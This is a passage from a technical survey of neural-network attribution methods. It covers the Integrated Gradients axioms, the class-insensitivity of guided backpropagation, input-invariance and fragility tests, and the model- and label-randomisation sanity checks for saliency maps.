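Sundararajan and colleagues reported that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail this test. The last row shows that whether layer-wise relevance propagation fails depends on the version. The version that includes the biases is the same as gradient times input, which passes because it depends only on the function, but its scores add up to 2 instead of 1. DeepLIFT fails because its ratios depend on the network's internal steps. In a single chain of neurons the intermediate differences cancel, but when a neuron has several inputs, the scores can depend on where the network applies its ReLUs.

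Sundararajan and colleagues defended the axiom by pointing out that training from different random starting points, for instance, can produce different weights that compute the same function. They argued that it would be undesirable for a doctor to get a different explanation for that reason alone. The axiom assumes that attributions should depend only on the function a network computes. But if faithfulness means describing the model's internal reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg later proposed, two networks that reach the same answers in different ways might deserve different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues were explaining how outputs depend on inputs, and acknowledged that they had not addressed the logic the network uses.

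### The formula and completeness

Integrated Gradients combines the gradient's independence from implementation with DeepLIFT's use of a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path completed. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a score of 1.

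That equals the whole change in the output, as completeness requires. The general proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. At any point on the line, the rate at which the output changes as α increases is

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each feature's term on the right side gives that feature's Integrated Gradients score. The scores therefore sum to the total change, provided that the function is continuous and the points where it has no derivative are rare enough to ignore, as they are in networks made of ReLUs and similar parts.

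Completeness implies Sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the entire change in the output, so it can't be zero when the output has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially useful when the output is used as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line, and 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. By completeness, the scores should add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and if they don't, the user needs more points. The user also has to choose the baseline, and later researchers found that this choice could change the scores a great deal.

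### Which methods satisfy the axioms

A straight line is only one way of getting from the baseline to the input. Any other smooth path γ also gives a set of scores:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα · dα

Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. They stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy four axioms:

- Implementation Invariance.
- Completeness.
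- Dummy, which they call Sensitivity(b): a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

For proof of this, they cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a shared project among participants who each demand a certain amount of it. The demands correspond to features and the cost to the output. The claim's wording needed correcting because an average of several path methods also satisfies the axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) state the result for averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

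Sundararajan and colleagues added a symmetry axiom to choose among the paths. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function.

The product x₁·x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), shows why. If a path raises x₁ first, the product stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit. The straight line gives each feature ½. The proof extends this to any path that isn't straight. Somewhere on such a path, one feature gets ahead of another, so one can construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch. The feature that lags behind then gets more credit.

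### Four answers for the smaller of two numbers

These results leave more freedom than the word "unique" suggests. Path methods and Shapley values divide the rise of 1 in min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3) in different ways:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (straight line) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values (average of both orders) | ½ | ½ |

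If x₁ goes up first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ goes up first, x₁ gets all of it. These two paths give opposite answers, yet both satisfy the four axioms. A path can also split the credit. For example, raising x₁ to 0.75, then x₂ to 3, and then x₁ to 1 gives x₁ a quarter of the credit and x₂ three quarters.

The symmetry axiom requires equal scores only when x₁ and x₂ have equal values, so it does not directly determine the scores at (1, 3). It selects the straight line because other paths violate symmetry in other cases. At (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁. Shapley values also satisfy symmetry, but they average over several paths, and the uniqueness result covers only methods that use a single path.

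Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore each have a uniqueness theorem, but they can give different attributions. The theorems don't contradict each other because they assume different axioms. For example, min(x₁, x₂) and x₁·x₂/3 are both 1 at (1, 3) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). If a missing feature is set to zero, Shapley values for the input (1, 3) use only those four points, so both functions get (½, ½). The consistency axiom requires these attributions to match, since each feature adds the same amount in both functions. Integrated Gradients uses the points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where the functions differ, and gives (1, 0) for the minimum but (½, ½) for the product.

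Researchers disagreed about which answer was better. Shrikumar and colleagues called it misleading to give all the credit to one input, because both are relevant to a minimum, and designed RevealCancel to give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred their own method for practical reasons. Shapley values average over every possible order of the features, and for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspected that images with some pixels from the input and others from the baseline might be out of distribution and distort the scores, a concern similar to their objection to the deletion test.

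### What the axioms rule out

A proof that a method satisfies an axiom rules out a particular defect for every network and every input, which no experiment on a sample of images can do. For example, a method that returned the outline of an animal whatever the network's weights were would violate Dummy, because it would highlight those pixels even for a network that ignored them. If an Integrated Gradients map looks odd, the way the network implements its function can't be the cause, and the scores always add up to the full change in output between the baseline and the input.

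Sundararajan and colleagues went further and wrote that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method, but it rules out only the artefacts that the axioms describe. For the minimum function, Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of 0, which a user could easily take to mean that x₂ didn't matter, although setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The axioms also constrain attributions less for real networks than for small formulas. The Dummy axiom applies only to features that the function ignores completely, and a trained image classifier probably responds at least slightly to almost every pixel.

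### The evidence from applications

The 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients contains no deletion test, although its three authors had run one for *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. Instead, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to five networks:

- For an ImageNet classifier, they compared maps with those from gradient times input and judged that Integrated Gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each image.
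- For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they showed one photograph of a retina. The scores were concentrated on what seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside, and they concluded that the network was using the boundaries.
- For a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" pointed to a number, as expected. The name "charles" also counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.
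- For a translation system, "morgen" in the German output got most of its credit from "morning" in the English input, and "und" from "and".
- For a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction, and all other pairs −3%.

Most of these examples suggest that the attributions are plausible, because the lesions and word pairs match what a person would expect. The attribution to "Charles" is more interesting because nobody would expect it, but the paper doesn't report replacing the name to see whether the prediction changed.

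The chemistry work produced a result that the researchers could check against the network's architecture. In another version of the network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical attribution scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically to the output.

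This is the best evidence of faithfulness in the paper, since the scores pointed to a fault that the researchers then confirmed in the network's design. However, it doesn't favour Integrated Gradients over simpler methods, because if the network treated those atoms identically, the plain gradient would presumably have given them identical scores too.

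## 2016–2018: clear pictures that do not depend on the decision

Sundararajan and colleagues used a formula with two inputs to show that guided backpropagation can ignore a feature that changes the output. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution (also called DeconvNet) drew clearer pictures than the plain gradient, but between 2016 and 2018 researchers found that, in real image classifiers, these pictures hardly changed when the methods were used to explain a different class.

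### The same picture for every class

The three methods differ mainly in how they send the class score back through a ReLU. The gradient passes a signal back only if the neuron's output was above zero when the network processed the image. Deconvolution passes back only positive signals, whatever the neuron's output was. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested the gradient, deconvolution and a hybrid very similar to guided backpropagation on AlexNet, an image classifier. These methods reuse information from the network's forward pass about which neurons were active and which of the neighbouring values in each max-pooling window was the largest, the only one max pooling keeps. For a photograph of a house, Mahendran and Vedaldi held this information fixed and changed the neuron that the map was supposed to explain,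 from the most active neuron to a random one, and then to a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The maps barely differed, particularly for the deepest layers.

Their result casts doubt on the earlier use of deconvolution to show what a single neuron responds to. Researchers would search a large collection of images for one that strongly activated the neuron, then apply deconvolution to it. If the neuron responds to dogs' faces, the search will find a dog's face. A method that only redraws its input will then also produce a clear dog's face, and so seem to show what the neuron responds to.

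The maps did contain some information about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs, and measured the overlap between each outline and a human-drawn one as a share of their combined area. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57% and the hybrid 56%. Deconvolution scored 48%, hardly better than the 46% they got by using the same blob for every photograph. So the gradient and the hybrid found whatever object stood out in the image, but choosing a different class didn't make them find a different object.

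Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found the same insensitivity in VGG-16, a deeper classifier. They gave it a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the top class and for several classes picked at random. Whichever class they chose, guided backpropagation produced a clean image of the cat, and deconvolution produced a cat with an odd texture. The gradient maps were very noisy but changed a lot from class to class. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

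The two teams disagree about the gradient, which Mahendran and Vedaldi had also found insensitive to the choice of neuron. They used different networks and may also have measured different kinds of similarity. Two noisy maps can look alike because the noise covers the same area, even if their pixel values are unrelated. A large distance between maps also isn't evidence that the gradient highlights the right pixels, since two maps of pure noise would be far apart too.

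### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

To explain the clear pictures, Nie and colleagues analysed a network that had learned nothing. It has an input layer, a layer of N small filters followed by a ReLU, and an output layer that computes the class scores. Each filter wᵢ slides over the image and responds to each patch yⱼ according to how well the two match. The score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ Vᵢⱼₖ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

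where Vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that class k gives to filter i at patch j. All the weights, in both w and V, are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

Each method fills in patch j of its map by adding up filters:

- The gradient adds the filters that are active on the patch, each multiplied by its class weight V.
- Guided backpropagation also adds only active filters, but leaves out those with a negative class weight.
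- Deconvolution leaves out filters with a negative class weight, but includes the inactive ones.

For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and there are eight filters, two pointing in each of four directions. In each pair, one filter has a class weight of +1 and the other −1. A filter is active if its first number is positive.

| Filter | Class weight | Active? | Gradient adds | Guided backpropagation adds | Deconvolution adds |
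|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −1 | yes | (−1, −1) | – | – |
| (1, −1) | +1 | yes | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | yes | (−1, 1) | – | – |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | no | – | – | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | no | – | – | – |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | no | – | – | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | no | – | – | – |
| **Total** | | | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

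Guided backpropagation returns twice the patch. For a second class with all the weights reversed, it would keep the other filter in each pair and return (2, 0) again.

The general argument has three steps. First, a filter is active only if it points at least partly in the same direction as the patch. Sideways components are as likely to point one way as the other, so they cancel when one averages over many active filters, and what remains points along the patch. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, and inactive filters count as zero, the average is

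c/√(2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

Second, the class weights are independent of the filters, so the filters with positive weights for any class, such as "tabby", are a random half of all the filters. With enough filters, the halves for different classes have the same average. The gradient also keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones.

Third, the method puts the patches back in their places and adds them where they overlap. If every patch has the same length ‖yⱼ‖, the sum is proportional to the original image. This gives the paper's first theorem, that for a large enough N the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image x for every class. Patches in real photographs differ in length, so dividing by ‖yⱼ‖ would make faint patches stand out more than in the original, but the picture would still be recognisable.

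The second theorem shows that the other two methods, the gradient and deconvolution, both produce something close to random noise in this network. Deconvolution fails to recover the image because it sums the inactive filters along with the active ones, and the average over all filters is zero.

### How many filters it takes

The number of filters needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of values in a filter. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours has 27 values, so for an error of 0.1, p/ε² is 27/0.01 = 2,700. Ignoring smaller factors, Nie and colleagues estimated that at most on the order of a thousand filters are needed.

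The estimate depends on filters being small. In a network where every neuron sees the whole image, each neuron takes 12,288 values even for a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, and the same calculation gives more than a million neurons. The experiments agreed with this, since such a network with 70,000 hidden neurons still gave a worse guided backpropagation picture than a network with 64 small filters.

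Deconvolution also produces recognisable pictures in practice because of max pooling. Signals are sent back only to the largest activation in each pooling window, which usually comes from an active filter. Pooling therefore removes most of the inactive filters, much as guided backpropagation does by checking the ReLU. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, deconvolution produced a picture of the cat instead of noise. The two methods don't match exactly, because pooling also discards active filters with smaller activations and has to select a filter even where none is active. Nie and colleagues suggest that this might cause the odd texture in deconvolution's pictures.

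### What holds for a trained network

The theorems assume random weights, so they do not apply directly to a trained classifier. Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for that case. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and disappear from the map. Later layers remove more patches. The resulting map is a copy of the photograph with much of the background missing, which they call partial image recovery.

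To explain why the copy is the same for every class, they argue that all the neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture, so any positive mixture of those pictures looks the same. Their evidence is that the weights going into two such neurons have very similar histograms. This is weak evidence, because a histogram doesn't record which weight belongs to which input, and two neurons with the same histogram could respond to quite different things.

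The experiments are more convincing. In one, the trained convolutional layers were kept but the fully connected layers were given random weights. The guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same, although the network could no longer classify anything. Researchers soon developed this kind of comparison into a general test. In another experiment, a photograph of a panda was altered so slightly that it looked the same, but VGG-16 now classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed.

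Nie and colleagues conclude that these two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is slightly too strong for trained networks, because the maps show which patches get through the convolutional layers and leave out background that an edge detector would keep. But those patches are the same for every class, so the maps can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

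This matters for a classifier like the one that recognised wolves by the snow. If that classifier were a network like VGG-16, guided backpropagation would probably draw the husky in fine detail and leave out much of the snow, because an even stretch of snow has few edges. The picture would look much the same whether the user asked about "wolf" or "husky", and it would highlight the animal, as the user hoped, even though the classifier relied on the snow.

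### Shifting the inputs

A different test compares two networks that behave identically on corresponding inputs. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a requirement called input invariance: if a transformation of the input makes no difference to the model, it shouldn't change the attribution either. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it:

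w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks have the same weights and the same outputs for corresponding inputs. Only the encoding of the data and the biases differ.

The effect already appears in a one-line linear model. Suppose a café predicts its daily sales of cold drinks as 2 × temperature + 100, with the temperature in degrees Celsius. Switching to kelvins adds 273 to every input, so the constant in the model becomes 100 − 2 × 273 = −446. On a day of 20 °C, the two versions compare as follows:

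| | Celsius | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2x + 100 | 2x − 446 |
| Input | 20 | 293 |
| Predicted sales | 140 | 140 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 40 | 586 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of 0 | 40 | 586 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at the freezing point of water | 40 | 40 |

The score of 586 is the difference between today's sales and the −446 drinks that the formula would predict at absolute zero. The score is correct, but this comparison is not useful to a café owner.

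Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The first version used pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the second from −1 to 0. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero, so it ignores the black background in the first version and the white strokes of the digit in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also gave different maps for the two versions.

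Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. It failed again when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to the images instead of a constant. The black baseline did not contain the pattern, so the checkerboard showed up in the map. The researchers also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with either baseline then showed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit.

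The obvious reply is that the baseline should move with the data. If the checkerboard is added to both the image and the baseline, the difference between them and the gradients along the path do not change, so the scores do not change either. Later papers made this an axiom called affine scale invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* states that the attributions must stay the same when the input, the baseline and the model are all converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists the axiom among the desirable properties of an attribution method, and *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) reports that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline both satisfy it.

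This reply seems right about the mathematics. The cat experiment shows the problem with choosing a baseline by a fixed rule, such as all zeros, without asking what it means in the data's encoding. Kindermans and colleagues accepted that normalising the data to cancel the shift would fix many of the methods, but they wanted a systematic way to choose a baseline. A badly chosen baseline for audio or text could go unnoticed, unlike a cat on top of a digit.

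Passing the input invariance test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The gradient and guided backpropagation both pass, because the shift leaves the weights and the active neurons unchanged. Yet guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for every class.

The gradient fails a similar test that shifts the outputs. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this amount can be any function of the image. For example, if someone adds 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel to the scores for both "wolf" and "husky", the classifier's probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each score now highlights the corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax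 Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem in Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's convolutional layers. Heatmaps meant to locate a football became badly distorted when computed from the scores, but did not change when computed from the probabilities. The gradient correctly describes the altered network's scores, which do depend on the corner pixel, but it does not explain the probabilities.

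### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the image. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, and tested maps made with the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. For each method, they searched for changes too small to see that would alter the map as much as possible but leave the predicted class the same. No pixel value could change by more than a set limit, which was 8 or less, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

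The search drastically changed the maps of all three methods, while the network's confidence stayed about the same. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the focus of each map moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

Even random changes of 8 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The maps changed less than this suggests. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 × 224 image would share only about 20, or 2%. The drastic changes to the maps needed a deliberate search, since Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes didn't much alter the maps' overall shape.

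Their explanation is that a deep network behaves like many nearly linear pieces joined together, and a small step can cross from one piece to another. Srinivas and Fleuret's function, which equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, does this at (1, 1):

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.99) | 3.96 | (1, 3) | (0.99, 2.97) |
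| (1.01, 1.01) | 4.04 | (3, 1) | (1.03, 3.01) |

The output hardly changes, but the ranking of the features by gradient reverses. Integrated Gradients barely changes because almost all of its path still lies in the first region. This may be why Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that an attacker can alter the map more when the image has more pixels, because many tiny changes can add up. They derive this for a single neuron that computes g(w·x). But in that model, every entry of the gradient grows or shrinks by the same proportion, so the relative scores never change. The derivation explains how the size of the gradient can change, but not how the highest scores can move from a truck to a cloud. They did find that maps for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to alter.

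Ghorbani and colleagues explicitly do not blame the attribution method for these results. The gradient correctly measures how the network responds to tiny changes around a particular image, both before and after the alteration, so the instability comes from the network. The network may reach the same prediction in a different way after the alteration, so a faithful map might have to change too.

That defence is less helpful to the doctor in their example, who sees a scan classified as malignant and wants to know where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the scan would move the highlighted area, the map is a poor guide to the tumour's location, even if it accurately describes the network's response to small changes.

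Their result also weakens the panda experiment as evidence for the gradient. The gradient's map changed when the prediction changed from "panda" to "busby", and Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the decision. But gradient maps can change just as drastically when the prediction stays the same, so the experiment needed a comparison with equally small alterations that left the prediction as "panda". It is better evidence against guided backpropagation and deconvolution, whose maps stayed the same when the prediction changed. A test that scored methods only on stability would have ranked those two above the gradient.

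## From 2018: tests that randomise the model or the labels

When Nie and colleagues gave random weights to the top layers of a trained classifier, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as before. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into two general tests, called sanity checks. One randomises the model's weights, and the other randomises its training labels. A map that describes what a model has learned should change when that learning is removed. Neither test alters the image, so the main objection to the deletion test doesn't apply.

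### How the two tests work

In the first test, the tester computes a map for an image with the trained network, replaces some of the weights with random numbers, recomputes the map and measures how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation makes progressively more of the network random, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working back towards the image. Independent randomisation replaces one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

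In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, one block of layers at a time, in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network until it gives the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. The network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares the network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Both networks have the same architecture and have been trained, but only the one trained on the true labels has learned how a digit's shape relates to its name. If a map looks the same for both networks,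 it can't be describing that relationship.

### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity:

- Rank correlation with signs: rank the pixels of each map from the most negative score to the most positive, and correlate the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.
- Rank correlation without signs: do the same after dropping the minus signs, so that a pixel with a large score in both maps counts as agreement even if one score is positive and the other negative.
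- SSIM, the structural similarity index: compare the maps patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern.
- HOG, histograms of oriented gradients: summarise the directions of the edges in each part of each map, and correlate the summaries.

They used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet photographs. They compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs to find out what counts as a low value. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

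### Which maps changed

Randomising the weights changed the maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM, but not those from guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. In one example, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided backpropagation produced practically the same map with the trained weights as with completely random ones, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

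Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps for guided backpropagation and confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical for early layers. The bug may also have made the two X-ray maps look more alike than they should. But Sixt and colleagues still found that guided backpropagation's map stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, which decides between the classes. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the map gets noisier under cascading randomisation, but its edges stay clear throughout. The corrected finding is therefore narrower, that guided backpropagation's map does not depend on the weights of the later layers but does depend on some earlier ones.

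Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produced maps that still showed a visible outline of the object after randomisation, but the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero when the signs of the values were kept.

### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. If black is coded as zero and serves as the baseline, the black background of a digit scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradient is pure noise.

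This shape raises the rank correlation computed without signs, but not the one computed with them. Suppose a fifth of the pixels belong to the digit and are equally bright, the rest are black, and two networks produce unrelated random gradients. If signs are ignored, the two maps have an expected rank correlation of about 0.98, because the background ranks last in both. With signs, the digit's pixels are as likely to rank above the background as below it, and the expected correlation is zero. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying a fixed image by random vectors instead of the gradient.

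Integrated Gradients therefore passes or fails depending on whether the tester keeps the signs. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, responded to the sanity checks by showing that it passes cascading randomisation when the signs are kept, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). Their response is right about the scores themselves. But researchers often display maps without signs, as Simonyan and colleagues did with the gradient, and someone looking at such a map would see a clean digit that came from the image, not the network.

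In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the weights. They repeated the checks on text classifiers and concluded that the results for images don't transfer directly to text.

A small change can make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation pass by using the gradients of all the class scores instead of one, and by setting pixels considered irrelevant to zero.

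### Maps that look like edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, most of the edges belong to the bird, so people can easily mistake a drawing of the edges for an explanation of the model's output.

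Adebayo and colleagues showed that the gradient of a network with a single filter can also act as an edge detector. The network's output is the sum of the filter's responses after a ReLU. The table below shows an example with one row of pixels, in which the filter computes −2 × the left neighbour + 1 × the pixel itself + 2 × the right neighbour. The weights are arbitrary and the network is untrained. Pixels beyond each end of the table have the same brightness as the last pixel shown at that end.

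| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| Active after the ReLU? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient of the output | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Each pixel affects the response at the position to its left with weight 2, at its own position with weight 1, and at the position to its right with weight −2. In a flat area all three responses are active, and the gradient is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Near the edge some are inactive, so their weights drop out of the sum and the gradient takes other values. The edge therefore stands out in the map even though the filter has no purpose. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but proved it only for a single layer.

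### How later layers lose their influence

Nie and colleagues had used a theorem about random networks to explain the pictures guided backpropagation produces. Sixt and colleagues found that a wider group of methods was also insensitive to later layers. These methods, which include several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, send a relevance score back through the network by their own rules instead of using the gradient. Sixt and colleagues gave a different explanation for the insensitivity.

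One popular version passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so each layer distributes relevance in shares that are never negative. The map depends on the product of all the layers' shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

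| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

After ten layers the two explanations differ by about one part in ten thousand. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passed on 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance, the total would still be conserved, but after two layers the explanation would be (2.5, −1.5) for "cat" and (−1.5, 2.5) for "dog".

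Sixt and colleagues proved the general result that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices with no negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall size of the scores or reverse all their signs. Researchers normalise a map before displaying it, which removes any difference in size. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because a neuron in a convolutional layer passes relevance only to a small area.

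They measured the effect on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10. They sent two random relevance vectors back from the top of the network and calculated the cosine similarity between the results, where 1 means the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 with most of the methods. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

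DeepLIFT and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation did not converge. The basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, and the gradient keeps its negative terms. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed only that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as their theory predicted, which is good evidence that the lack of such interaction causes convergence.

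They suggested two reasons why hardly anyone had noticed. When a map looks unreasonable, people tend to blame the network rather than the attribution method. The usual photographs also contain only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They acknowledged that the problem may not matter in some applications. For example, local features may be enough to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, because the scan contains no competing evidence for another class.

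*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these maps barely change with the weights, but argues that they represent the input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. This might explain how such methods have helped researchers find classifiers that rely on irrelevant features. For example, a map could reveal that a network uses a watermark without showing which class the watermark supports.

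### Whether the images decide the result

A map may also stay the same because the image contains little else to highlight. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a map for a network trained to read digits should highlight it. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that similar maps for the two networks would then not be evidence about the attribution method. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

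They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should look somewhere else than a random one, and compared the gradient with guided backpropagation:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On a complete digit, guided backpropagation's map for this network was clearly different from its map for a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
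- They put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. With this network, which reached 77% accuracy, both methods highlighted the espresso. With a random network they highlighted both photographs.

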